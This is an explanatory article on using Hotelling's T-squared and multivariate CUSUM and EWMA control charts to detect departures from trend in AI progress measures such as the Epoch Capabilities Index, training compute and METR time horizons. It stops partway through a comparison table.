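# Hotelling's T-squared, Multivariate CUSUM and Multivariate EWMA Charts for Monitoring Several AI Trends at Once

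## Control charts, AI trend residuals and false alarms

A control chart is a graph that helps people tell a real change in a repeated measurement from its ordinary scatter. Each measurement is plotted against time, and a horizontal line marks the value beyond which someone should look for a cause. Walter Shewhart introduced the method at an AT&T factory in 1924. He separated the variation that a process always has ("common causes") from variation with a specific source that can be found and removed ("special causes") (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*). The chart is meant to help people react only to special causes.

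A multivariate control chart monitors several measurements at once by condensing them into one number and raising an alarm when that number crosses a limit. The three standard designs are Hotelling's T-squared chart, the multivariate cumulative sum chart (MCUSUM) and the multivariate exponentially weighted moving average chart (MEWMA). Engineers use them in factories, but the arithmetic is not specific to machine parts. AI progress is also tracked through several related measurements, including benchmark scores, the computation used for training, and the length of task a system can finish. People who follow these measurements want to detect a departure from trend quickly, without raising a false alarm every time a score comes out a little high.

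### Baseline, limit and alarm

*Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006), an overview of the field, describes two phases in the use of control charts. In Phase I, the user studies a stretch of past observations, called the baseline, checks that no change occurred in it, and uses it to estimate normal behaviour. In Phase II, the monitoring period, the user compares each new observation with a control limit derived from the baseline. A value above the limit is an alarm, but it does not identify its cause, which someone still has to find.

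A chart can fail by raising an alarm when nothing has changed or by taking a long time to raise one after a change. The false-alarm rate α is the probability that a single new observation raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of observations until an alarm, and it should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change.

The two quantities have a simple link when observations are independent of one another. The first false alarm then comes exactly at observation *k* with probability

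$$(1-\alpha)^{k-1}\,\alpha ,$$

and the average of *k* under this distribution is 1/α. A false-alarm rate of 0.005 per quarter therefore means one false alarm in 200 quarters on average, or one in fifty years. The average hides a wide spread. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first five years is 1 − 0.995²⁰, nearly 10%, and half of all such charts would give their first false alarm within about 139 quarters.

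Widening the limits reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real shifts. The table gives the ARL for a chart on a single series with normally distributed, independent observations and limits on both sides of the mean. The last two columns assume a lasting shift in the mean of one and two standard deviations, respectively.

| Limit, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate | ARL, no change | ARL, shift of 1 | ARL, shift of 2 |
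|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.0455 | 22 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 2.81 | 0.0050 | 200 | 28 | 4.8 |
| 3.00 | 0.0027 | 370 | 44 | 6.3 |

With quarterly data, a chart that gives one false alarm in fifty years takes seven years on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. That is a poor trade-off for anyone monitoring AI, and it explains much of the interest in charts that accumulate evidence over several observations, such as MCUSUM and MEWMA, and in charts that pool several series.

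### What the three AI series measure

The first series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's overview) into one scale, inferring each benchmark's difficulty from models that have taken several. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The record is 174, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached on its release on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the previous high at 169 and noted that the new score lies above the earlier trend, but cautioned that it is "just one data point". OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it, according to Zvi, in *AI #195*. The index measures performance on benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried both models and four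 others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Training compute, the second series, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). It measures an input to progress, whereas the index measures a result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, than for open models. Few systems have both a compute figure and a task horizon, so a joint chart has fewer data points than either series alone.

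The third series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI completes about half the time. The horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). How well the horizon applies to ordinary work is in dispute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on usage at OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolating the horizon greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks an AI can accomplish. If Naam is right, an alarm on this series could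 reflect a real change on METR's tasks and still mislead readers about AI's ability to do research.

### From trend to residual

All three series grow, so a chart with a fixed limit on the raw values would eventually raise an alarm on growth alone. The remedy is to chart the residuals, which are the observed values minus the values the fitted trend line gives for the same dates. Chang and Ghafariasl describe a similar practice in industry, where charts use the differences between observed and predicted values when successive observations depend on each other.

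The ECI gives a worked case. Epoch AI lists thirteen successive record scores by reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, and describes their growth as linear at 14 points a year. An ordinary least-squares line through the thirteen scores has a slope of 14.2 points a year and starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024. Five of the residuals are:

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line | Residual |
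|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 141.02 | +1.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 150.07 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 152.44 | −2.15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 160.13 | +1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 161.95 | +0.53 |

The standard deviation of all thirteen residuals is about 1.2 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty of the scores themselves. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.95 to 164.88, so the model's true position may well be below the trend line. Epoch also refits the index whenever new models and benchmarks come in, which changes old scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and Epoch's November newsletter gives it 169. The model had not changed, yet the two scores differ by more than twice the standard deviation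 of the residuals. Extending the line to November 2026 gives 167.9, which would put Fable 5.2 about six points above trend, but its score comes from a different edition of the index than the scores used to fit the line. Values charted together should all come from a single edition.

Compute and horizons also need a log transformation, because they grow by a roughly constant factor rather than a constant amount. Growth by a constant factor is a steepening curve on a raw scale but a straight line on a log scale, where a constant doubling time becomes a constant slope. Taking logarithms also keeps residuals comparable over time. A system whose horizon is 50% above trend exceeds it by 30 minutes when the trend is at one hour, and by eight hours when the trend is at sixteen. In base-2 logarithms the residual is log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 doublings in both cases, so the same control limit can be used at both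 dates.

As an invented example, suppose a system is released when the horizon trend stands at 8 hours and the compute trend at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If METR measures a horizon of 12 hours and the developer used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the residuals are +0.58 doublings for the horizon and log₁₀ 0.75 = −0.12 for compute. With an ECI residual of +1.6 points, the system's residual vector is (1.6, −0.12, 0.58). The charts in the following sections take such vectors as input.

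The ECI needs no logarithm, since Epoch built it as a linear scale. At its launch, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, close to the four months on METR's plot. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures AI capability.

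Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It found that, on that scale, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises close to linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series that crosses the flat stretch can run above its trend line for a while even if the underlying ability has not accelerated.

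### How residuals vary together

Variance, covariance and correlation describe how residuals scatter, singly and in pairs. Here are five invented quarters of residuals, with an average of zero in each row:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (points) | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Horizon (doublings) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The variance of a series is the sum of its squared deviations from the mean, divided by one less than the number of observations. That gives 10/4 = 2.5 for the ECI row and 0.56/4 = 0.14 for the horizon row. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) The covariance replaces the squares by products across the two rows: (0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0)/4 = 0.35. It is positive because the two residuals mostly fall on the same side of their trends together. Its size depends on the units, so one divides by both standard deviations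 to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

$$r=\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{2.5}\,\sqrt{0.14}}\approx 0.59 .$$

The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 0.35\\ 0.35 & 0.14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The real residuals are likely to be correlated. The same models produce all three series, so one unusually strong release can raise both the index and the horizon in the same quarter. The tasks are also similar, since METR's horizon is based on software tasks and the ECI includes software benchmarks. Finally, a training run larger than the trend predicts should improve the model's results on whatever it is later tested on.

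Direct evidence on the correlation between residuals is harder to find. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two benchmarks belong to different categories. But these are correlations between scores, and any two series that rise over the same years have highly correlated values, even if their deviations from trend are unrelated. The correlation between residuals may be much lower than 0.73, so a user has to estimate it from the residuals themselves.

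### Three charts, three chances to be wrong

The obvious way to monitor three series is to keep three charts. Suppose each has a false-alarm rate of 0.005 per quarter. If the residuals are independent, the probability that at least one chart raises a false alarm in a given quarter is

$$1-(1-0.005)^3\approx 0.0149 .$$

The ARL without a change drops from 200 quarters to 67, or from fifty years to under seventeen. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* makes the same calculation for the usual limits of three standard deviations, where the ARL is 370 for one chart and about 124 for three.

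Correlation lowers the joint false alarm rate, because correlated charts tend to raise their false alarms in the same quarter. For normally distributed residuals with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, the joint rate is about 0.013. At 0.9 it is a little under 0.01, and if the three residuals were perfectly correlated it would be 0.005, the same as for a single chart. A user who does not know the correlation can say only that the joint rate is between 0.005 and 0.015. Wider limits on each chart would lower the joint rate but lengthen the delay in detecting a real change. Separate charts can also miss an unusual combination of residuals that are each within their own limits, such as an index well above trend and a horizon well below it.

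Bersimis and colleagues repeat the statistician J. Edward Jackson's requirements for any multivariate procedure. It must show whether the process is in control, have a specified overall probability of a false alarm, account for the relationships among the variables, and help to find what went wrong. Three separate charts control the overall probability poorly and don't account for the relationships. So the first problem is how to combine several correlated residuals into one alarm.

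That alarm's stated false-alarm rate may not be reliable. The formula ARL = 1/α assumes that α is known, which requires knowing the mean, the trend and the covariance matrix. For three series, the covariance matrix alone has six distinct values to estimate. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as a standard guideline for setting up a control chart, and Epoch's list of record scores by reasoning models has thirteen.

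## Hotelling's T-squared: distance from trend, allowing for correlation

The standard way to combine correlated measurements into one alarm comes from bombsight testing in the Second World War. Harold Hotelling, an American statistician, worked with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which supported the armed forces. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics traces his multivariate control charts to that work. He described the bombsight tests in a confidential 1944 report and published most of it in 1947.

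Hotelling's *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* describes tests in which crews dropped bombs on a target and recorded two errors for each bomb. The range error was the miss along the aircraft's direction of flight, and the deflection error was the miss to the side. Someone had to use these two errors to decide whether the bomb, or the equipment, crew or procedure used to drop it, was defective. This required drawing a boundary around the target and accepting every bomb that fell inside it.

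Deflection errors were distinctly larger than range errors, because a crew can't easily correct a course that is too far left or right in the last seconds before release. The two errors also showed some sign of a small correlation. Normal bombs therefore landed in an elliptical swarm. Hotelling compared the seemingly natural choice of a circle with an ellipse of matching shape, each containing 99% of normal bombs. The ellipse covers less ground because normal bombs fall more densely at every point inside it than at any point outside it. Nobody knows beforehand how a faulty sight will scatter bombs, but Hotelling presumed that more of these bombs would probably land in the larger circle and pass as normal. Someone who knew exactly how a defect scatters bombs might find a better region than the ellipse.

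The benefit was modest for the bombs. Hotelling calculated from data on 260 of them that the mean squared distance from the target, which treats all directions alike, was 95.5% efficient as a measure of overall scatter, so it needs about 5% more bombs to match the precision of the best measure. For two standardised residuals with a correlation of 0.7, his formula gives an efficiency of only 67%, which means about 50% more observations.

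Hotelling recommended separate charts for the average point of impact, the scatter around it, and each kind of error. He added a chart of a single statistic that combines them all to measure general accuracy. The modern T-squared chart applies that statistic to any number of series.

### The formula and its limit

Let **x** be the residual vector for one quarter, **x̄** the mean residual vector over the baseline, and *S* the covariance matrix. Then

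$$T^2=(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})'\,S^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}).$$

The difference **x** − **x̄** lists how far each residual lies from its baseline average. If each trend line is fitted by ordinary least squares over the baseline period, the residuals average zero over that period and **x̄** is zero. *S*⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and multiplying by it is the equivalent, for several series, of dividing by the variance for one. The prime turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number. With one series the formula reduces to (*x* − *x̄*)²/*s*², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean.

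With two series the matrix is easy to write out. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two differences, each divided by its standard deviation, and let *r* be their correlation:

$$T^2=\frac{z_1^2-2r\,z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-r^2}.$$

The correlation enters mainly through the middle term. If *r* is positive, that term lowers T-squared when the two residuals have the same sign and raises it when they have opposite signs.

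The five invented quarters in the previous section gave standard deviations of 1.58 points for the ECI and 0.37 doublings for the horizon, and a correlation of 0.59. Suppose a new system is 1.6 points above the ECI trend and 0.58 doublings above the horizon trend. Its standardised residuals are 1.01 and 1.55, and T-squared is 2.42. Recording the horizon in tenfold increases instead of doublings would give the same T-squared, because it does not depend on the units of the series.

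To set a limit, one needs to know how T-squared behaves when nothing has changed. If the residuals follow a multivariate normal distribution and the user knows the true covariance matrix, T-squared has a chi-square distribution with *p* degrees of freedom, where *p* is the number of series. This is the distribution of a sum of *p* squared independent standard normal variables. For two series, the probability that T-squared exceeds a value *c* is simply

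$$P(T^2>c)=e^{-c/2},$$

so a false-alarm rate of 0.005 requires a limit of −2 ln 0.005 = 10.6. For one series the limit is 7.88, the square of the 2.81 standard deviations that gave the same rate on a single chart. For three it is 12.84. The chart has no lower limit, since, as Bersimis and colleagues explain, small values only mean that a point lies close to its target.

Adding a series can remove an alarm, because it raises the alarm limit but may not raise T-squared. Hotelling cites a theorem that a set of observations never gives a smaller T with all the variables than with some of them, so a third series can only raise T-squared or leave it unchanged. Suppose the index residual is +1.3 standard deviations, the horizon residual is −1.3, and their correlation is 0.7. T-squared is then 11.3, which is an alarm on a chart of two series. If the user adds training compute and its residual is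 exactly the value predicted from the other two, T-squared stays at 11.3, which is below the limit for three series, and the alarm disappears.

The chi-square limit is too low when *S* is an estimate, and PRIMER-e's *Classical multivariate control chart* gives a higher limit for that case. Hotelling first drew the control lines for his overall figure from the chi-square distribution and later found the error appreciable, even though his covariance matrix had 256 degrees of freedom. The limit also assumes that successive vectors are independent. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) warns of many false alarms when a user ignores dependence between vectors.

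### An ellipse instead of a box

Suppose from here on that the standardised residuals of the index and the horizon have a known correlation of 0.7. The table compares three quarters. The fourth column gives the probability of a T-squared at least as large if nothing has changed, and the last column shows whether two separate charts with limits at ±3.0 standard deviations would signal.

| Index, horizon | Sum of squares | T-squared | Probability | T-squared chart | Separate charts |
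|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5, +1.5 | 4.5 | 2.65 | 0.27 | no alarm | no alarm |
| +1.5, −1.5 | 4.5 | 15.0 | 0.0006 | alarm | no alarm |
| +3.1, +2.2 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 0.008 | no alarm | alarm |

A measure that ignores correlation, such as the plain sum of squares, gives the first two quarters the same value. But two series that usually move together will often both be 1.5 standard deviations above trend, and will very rarely be that far from trend in opposite directions. With a residual standard deviation of 1.2 points, the ECI in the second quarter is only 1.8 points above trend, which would not stand out on its own. A model that did well on short benchmark questions and badly on long software tasks could produce these opposite deviations, and so could a measurement error in either series.

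All points with the same T-squared lie on an ellipse. With a correlation of 0.7 and a limit of 10.6, the ellipse is long and narrow and runs diagonally. It reaches (3.0, 3.0) where the residuals agree, but only (1.26, −1.26) where they are opposed. Two separate charts with limits at ±3.0 mark out a box instead. The chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is 0.0049, almost the same as for the ellipse, so the comparison is fair. The box has an area of 36 and the ellipse 23.8 (in squared standard deviations). As in Hotelling's argument about the circle, the larger region will accept more abnormal points if these could fall anywhere.

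However, the ellipse extends to 3.26 standard deviations on either axis, so part of it lies outside the box. This is why the third quarter in the table does not trigger an alarm. That quarter's index residual is large, but the horizon is also high, which makes the index less surprising.

The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example where this difference matters, using 20 groups of four observations on two characteristics with a correlation of 0.92. The T-squared chart raises alarms for groups 10 and 20, while separate charts of the group averages raise none. A looser limit does not explain the extra alarms, because the software sets the T-squared chart's false-alarm rate at 0.0054, the joint rate of two independent charts with three-sigma limits. In both groups each average is ordinary, but the two averages together do not fit the usual relationship between the characteristics.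 When the author removes these groups and recalculates the mean and covariance matrix, group 6 also crosses the limit, so cleaning a baseline can take several rounds.

### Noncentrality

After a lasting change, the residual vectors scatter around a new centre. Write **δ** for the shift in the mean vector and Σ for the true covariance matrix. The noncentrality is

$$\lambda^2=\boldsymbol\delta'\,\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta ,$$

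which is the T-squared formula applied to the shift itself. The chance that a quarter raises an alarm depends on the shift only through this number.

The reason is easier to see on different axes. For two series, the new axes are the sum and the difference of the standardised residuals, each divided by its own standard deviation. These new variables are uncorrelated and both have a variance of one, so the ellipse becomes a circle and T-squared is the ordinary squared distance from its centre. Normal scatter is the same in every direction, so a shift of a given length moves the same share of points outside the circle, whatever its direction. The squared length of the shift on these axes is λ². The same reasoning applies to more than two series, with a sphere in place of the circle.

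The table gives the results for a correlation of 0.7 and a limit of 10.6.

| Lasting shift in index, horizon (standard deviations) | Noncentrality | Chance of an alarm per quarter | ARL in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.18 | 0.028 | 35 |
| +1, 0 | 1.96 | 0.053 | 19 |
| +1, −1 | 6.67 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| +1.29, +1.29 | 1.96 | 0.053 | 19 |
| +0.54, −0.54 | 1.96 | 0.053 | 19 |

The chart detects a shift of one standard deviation about eleven times faster when the series move apart than when they rise together. This is a drawback for AI monitoring, because a general acceleration would raise both series. The three shifts with a noncentrality of 1.96 look different on a graph, but the chart takes 19 quarters on average to detect each of them.

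Bersimis and colleagues note that the proofs of this property assume a known covariance matrix and independent, normally distributed observations. If a user estimates *S* from one short baseline, errors in the estimate make the chart too sensitive in some directions and not sensitive enough in others, so two shifts with the same noncentrality may take different times to detect.

T-squared also stays the same if every residual changes sign. Residuals of −3.1 in both series give 11.3, as do residuals of +3.1, so a sharp slowdown and a sharp acceleration raise the same alarm. An alarm can also occur when neither trend has changed. If both series keep to their trends with the same scatter as before, but their correlation drops from 0.7 to zero, points off the diagonal become common. The chance of an alarm then rises from 0.005 to about 0.08 per quarter, or one alarm every three years. This could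 happen if METR's tasks and the benchmarks in the index came to test less similar abilities.

### Tracing an alarm to a series

Looking at each residual separately does not always show which series caused an alarm. In the quarter with residuals of +1.5 and −1.5, both are well within ordinary limits. Mason, Tracy and Young addressed the problem by splitting T-squared into independent parts that add up to the total. For two series the split is

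$$T^2=T^2_{\text{index}}+T^2_{\text{horizon}\,\cdot\,\text{index}} .$$

The term for the index is its squared standardised residual, 1.5² = 2.25. The other term measures how far the horizon lies from the value predicted from the index. With a correlation of 0.7, an index residual of +1.5 predicts a horizon residual of 0.7 × 1.5 = +1.05. The observed value is −1.5, which is 2.55 lower. The errors in such predictions have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.714, so the horizon is 3.57 standard deviations below its predicted value, which gives a squared distance of 12.75. The two terms add up to 15.0.

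An analyst can compare each term with 7.88, the chi-square limit for a single series. The index term is far below this limit, and the term for the horizon given the index is far above it. Neither residual is extreme, so the alarm comes from the relation between them. The follow-up paper, *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals* (1997), links the conditional terms to a regression of one variable on others, so ordinary regression software can compute them.

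The split depends on the order of the series. In a quarter when the index is three standard deviations above trend and the horizon is exactly on trend, T-squared is 17.6. If the analyst starts with the index, it contributes 9.0 and the horizon given the index contributes 8.6. Both exceed 7.88, so both series look responsible. If the analyst starts with the horizon, it contributes zero and the index given the horizon contributes 17.6, so only the index looks responsible. Both splits are correct. They differ because a horizon on trend is unremarkable by itself but surprising when the index is so high, and only the first split judges the horizon given the index.

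Three series have 6 possible orders and 12 different terms, and ten series have more than 3.6 million orders and 5,120 terms. In practice, an analyst can check the individual terms first, then the pairs, and go further only if these don't explain the alarm. Knowledge of the subject can also settle the order. A developer chooses the training compute before anyone can test the model, so asking whether a benchmark result is high given the compute is more useful for finding a cause than asking whether the compute is high given the result.

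Douglas Hawkins proposed a related method called regression adjustment in 1991. For each series, the user charts the deviation from the value predicted by all the other series, divided by the standard deviation of that prediction error. The square of this adjusted value is the last term in a Mason–Tracy–Young split when that series is placed last. The method works best when one series shifts and the others do not. Suppose the index rises permanently by three standard deviations and the horizon does not move. A plain chart of the index with limits at ±2.81 raises an alarm in 58% of the following quarters. A chart of the adjusted index does so in 92%, because the horizon helps predict the scatter that the two series share.

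The adjusted chart of the horizon is less helpful here. The horizon has not shifted, but the higher index leads the regression to predict a higher horizon, so the adjusted horizon value falls beyond its limit in 55% of quarters. Someone who concluded that every series beyond its adjusted limit had shifted would be wrong about the horizon in those quarters. Plotting the unadjusted residuals beside the adjusted ones guards against this mistake, because the horizon's unadjusted residuals would still scatter around zero.

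If exactly one of the two series has shifted, the best simple guess is that it was the one with the larger standardised residual. Ranking the series by their adjusted values gives the same answer. For a correlation of 0.7, this guess is right for about 90% of alarms after a shift of two standard deviations and about 95% after three. These figures assume that the analyst knows the covariance matrix and that only one series moved, and both assumptions are optimistic for AI data.

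*Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic* (Lee, 2018) reviews interpretation methods based on the decomposition and demonstrates one in R. In simulations, neural networks and support vector machines (another kind of trained classifier) have been better than the traditional decomposition at identifying the shifted series. But these classifiers learn from examples of shifts, and nobody has a collection of confirmed shifts in AI trends to train them on. The user would have to invent examples, and the classifier's accuracy would depend on how closely the next real change resembled them.

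### Small lasting shifts

The T-squared chart uses only the latest residual vector. If both series settle half a standard deviation above their trends, the noncentrality is 0.29 and the chart takes 107 quarters on average, or nearly 27 years, to raise an alarm, compared with 50 years when nothing has changed.

Evidence for such a shift builds up over time, but each T-squared value uses only one quarter's residuals. Suppose both residuals are +1.2 standard deviations for seven consecutive quarters. T-squared is 1.69 in each quarter, far below the limit of 10.6. If the quarters are independent, the average of the seven residual vectors has one-seventh of the variance of a single vector, so its T-squared is seven times as large, or about 11.9, which is above the limit.

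Hotelling could use averages because he had a whole sample of bombs from each new lot. AI series provide perhaps one residual vector a quarter, so a chart that averaged separate seven-quarter blocks would produce one reading every 21 months. A shift that began halfway through a block would also have only half its effect on that reading. Chang and Ghafariasl describe the T-squared chart as the most common multivariate chart but insensitive to small shifts. MCUSUM and MEWMA address this by carrying past deviations forward, and they still give a new reading with every observation.

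## One combined chart or several separate ones

MCUSUM and MEWMA combine the series using the same distance as T-squared, so a user still has to decide whether to combine them at all. The case for combining them is that a real change in AI progress should move all three AI series together, because the same models produce them. Three series moving together are more evidence than one, so a combined chart should raise its alarm sooner.

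The last step is weak because a common cause that makes the series change together also makes their ordinary scatter correlated, so the series carry some of the same information.

### What a common cause does to the evidence

Suppose the three residuals have a standard deviation of one and each pair has a correlation *r*. If all three rise permanently by one standard deviation, the noncentrality (the T-squared distance of the shift) is

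$$\lambda^2=\frac{3}{1+2r}.$$

When three series each rise by one standard deviation, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the shift is 3 if the series are independent and 1.25 if every pair has a correlation of 0.7. The table gives the average delay of a T-squared chart with a limit of 12.84, which produces one false alarm every 200 quarters on average.

| Lasting rise of one standard deviation in | Noncentrality, *r* = 0 | ARL in quarters | Noncentrality, *r* = 0.7 | ARL in quarters |
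|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three series | 3.00 | 14 | 1.25 | 42 |
| two series | 2.00 | 24 | 2.78 | 15 |
| one series | 1.00 | 52 | 2.36 | 19 |

When the series are independent, the combined chart detects a general rise most easily, which is the benefit expected from combining them. At a correlation of 0.7, a general rise is the hardest change to detect, and the chart takes more than twice as long to detect all three series accelerating as it does to detect one diverging from the others.

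A chart of the index alone, with the same false-alarm rate, takes 28 quarters to detect a rise of one standard deviation. Adding the horizon lengthens the delay to 35 quarters if both series rise, and adding compute lengthens it to 42. Each extra series raises the alarm limit but, at this correlation, adds little new evidence about a common rise. Even an unlimited number of such series would raise the noncentrality only to 1/0.7, or 1.43. For three series, a T-squared chart detects a common rise of this size more slowly than a chart of any one of them once their correlation exceeds about 0.35.

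As with two series, the reason is the shape of the scatter. The sum of the three residuals divided by √3 has a variance of 2.4, while the difference of two residuals divided by √2 has a variance of only 0.3. A general acceleration raises all three residuals together, which is the direction in which they already vary most, so it looks like a quarter of shared noise.

T-squared ignores the sign of a shift, so half of its false alarms come from quarters in which the residuals have a negative sum. Someone who wants to detect only accelerations doesn't need these alarms. Fassò, who developed a one-sided alternative, objects to them and to the loss of efficiency.

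### Whether a change would move the series equally

The three series also won't necessarily move together. Faster growth in training spending could raise all three, but a better training method could raise the index and the horizon while compute stays on trend. Training aimed at long software tasks might raise only the horizon, and a new edition of the index could shift only the index, without any change in the models.

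Even a general acceleration may shift the two series by different numbers of standard deviations, the unit that matters for the chart. At the launch ratio of five index points per doubling of the horizon, a rise of 1.2 points, which is one standard deviation of the index residuals, corresponds to 0.24 doublings. If the horizon residuals have a standard deviation of 0.37 doublings, as in the invented data used earlier, the horizon rises by only 0.65 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two series, this joint rise has a noncentrality of 1.005, compared with 1.000 for the index alone.

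The horizon has accelerated, but it adds almost nothing here because its rise of 0.65 standard deviations is close to the 0.7 we would predict from the index alone.

### A direction fixed in advance

A user who knows beforehand which change to look for can do much better. J. D. Healy showed in 1987 that the optimal cumulative sum chart for a known shift **δ** needs only one number per quarter, a weighted sum of the residuals. The weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹**δ**, where Σ is the covariance matrix. In the version that Bersimis and colleagues give, the chart computes

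$$S_i=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{i-1}+\mathbf a'\mathbf x_i-\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\right),\qquad \mathbf a=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol\delta}{\lambda},$$

where **x**ᵢ is the residual vector of quarter *i*, measured from its baseline mean. Each quarter the user takes the weighted sum, subtracts half the value it should have after the shift, and adds the result to the running total. The total goes back to zero whenever it would become negative, and an alarm follows when it exceeds a limit. Because the vectors have become single numbers, all the theory for charts of one series applies.

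For an equal rise in three equally correlated series, Healy's chart weights the series equally. The sum of the residuals, divided by 2.68, has a standard deviation of one, and the rise shifts its mean by 1.12, the square root of 1.25. The noncentrality is still 1.25, but the rise has to stand out from scatter in three dimensions on the T-squared chart and in only one on Healy's chart.

Several separate gains add up here. For a common rise of one standard deviation, and always with one false alarm in 200 quarters:

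- T-squared takes 42 quarters on average.
- The weighted sum of the latest quarter, with limits on both sides at ±2.81, takes 22.
- The same sum with an upper limit only, at 2.58, takes 14.
- Healy's cumulative chart takes about 6.

If every residual is exactly +1, the running total grows by 0.56 a quarter and passes its limit of 3.19 in the sixth quarter. Most of the improvement comes from testing only for a shift in one direction and accumulating the results over successive quarters. The extra series contribute little, since a one-sided cumulative chart of the index alone would take about 7 quarters to signal.

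In *Optimal multivariate control charts based on linear combination of normal variables*, García-Bustos, Plaza and colleagues (2020) also note that many multivariate charts use quadratic forms, as T-squared does, and are slow to detect a shift in a specific direction. They propose charts of linear combinations instead.

However, Healy's chart performs poorly when the assumed direction is wrong. The next table shows average delays in quarters for three versions of the chart at a correlation of 0.7. The delays come from David Siegmund's approximation for cumulative sums, so small differences mean little.

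| Chart aimed at a rise in | All three rise | Index and horizon rise | Only the index rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 6 | 12 | 35 |
| index and horizon | 28 | 3 | 11 |
| index only | 61 | 9 | 4 |

The weights explain the bad cells. A chart aimed at the index and horizon gives each a weight of 0.83 and gives compute a weight of −1.17. It measures how much better the index and horizon are than compute would predict, so most of the signal cancels when compute rises too. The chart aimed at the index alone subtracts part of the other two series in the same way. Its weighted sum is Hawkins's regression-adjusted index, described in the previous section.

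According to *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance* (Fricker, 2022; first appeared in 2007), Healy's chart is better than Ronald Crosier's direction-free cumulative chart when the shift is exactly as expected, but worse for other shifts, including some close to the expected one. How close two shifts are depends on the axes used. A rise in all three series and a rise in two of them point 35 degrees apart on a graph of the standardised residuals, but 63 degrees apart on axes that remove the correlation.

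### Separate charts with wider limits

With a separate chart for each series, the user doesn't have to choose a direction. In 1985 William Woodall and Matoteng Ncube proposed running one cumulative sum chart per series and raising an alarm as soon as any chart signals. The user can also run the charts on the principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the series. For three equally correlated series, the first component is their sum, so a general acceleration would show up in that component and disagreements among the series would show up in the other two.

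The limits have to allow for the number of charts. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate equally among them. For three charts with upper limits only and a joint rate of 0.005 per quarter, each chart gets 0.00167, which raises its limit from 2.58 to 2.94 standard deviations. The joint rate then cannot exceed 0.005, whatever the correlations are. If the correlation is 0.7, the joint rate is 0.0042, or one false alarm every 59 years on average instead of every 50. A user who trusted that correlation could lower the limits to 2.88, which would bring the joint rate back up to 0.005.

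To show how much separate charts lose by ignoring the correlation, the table compares them with the T-squared chart and with an equally weighted sum that has only an upper limit. The separate charts have upper limits at 2.88. All three designs use only the latest quarter, and each gives one false alarm in 200 quarters if the correlation is 0.7.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | T-squared | Three separate charts | Weighted sum |
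|---|---|---|---|
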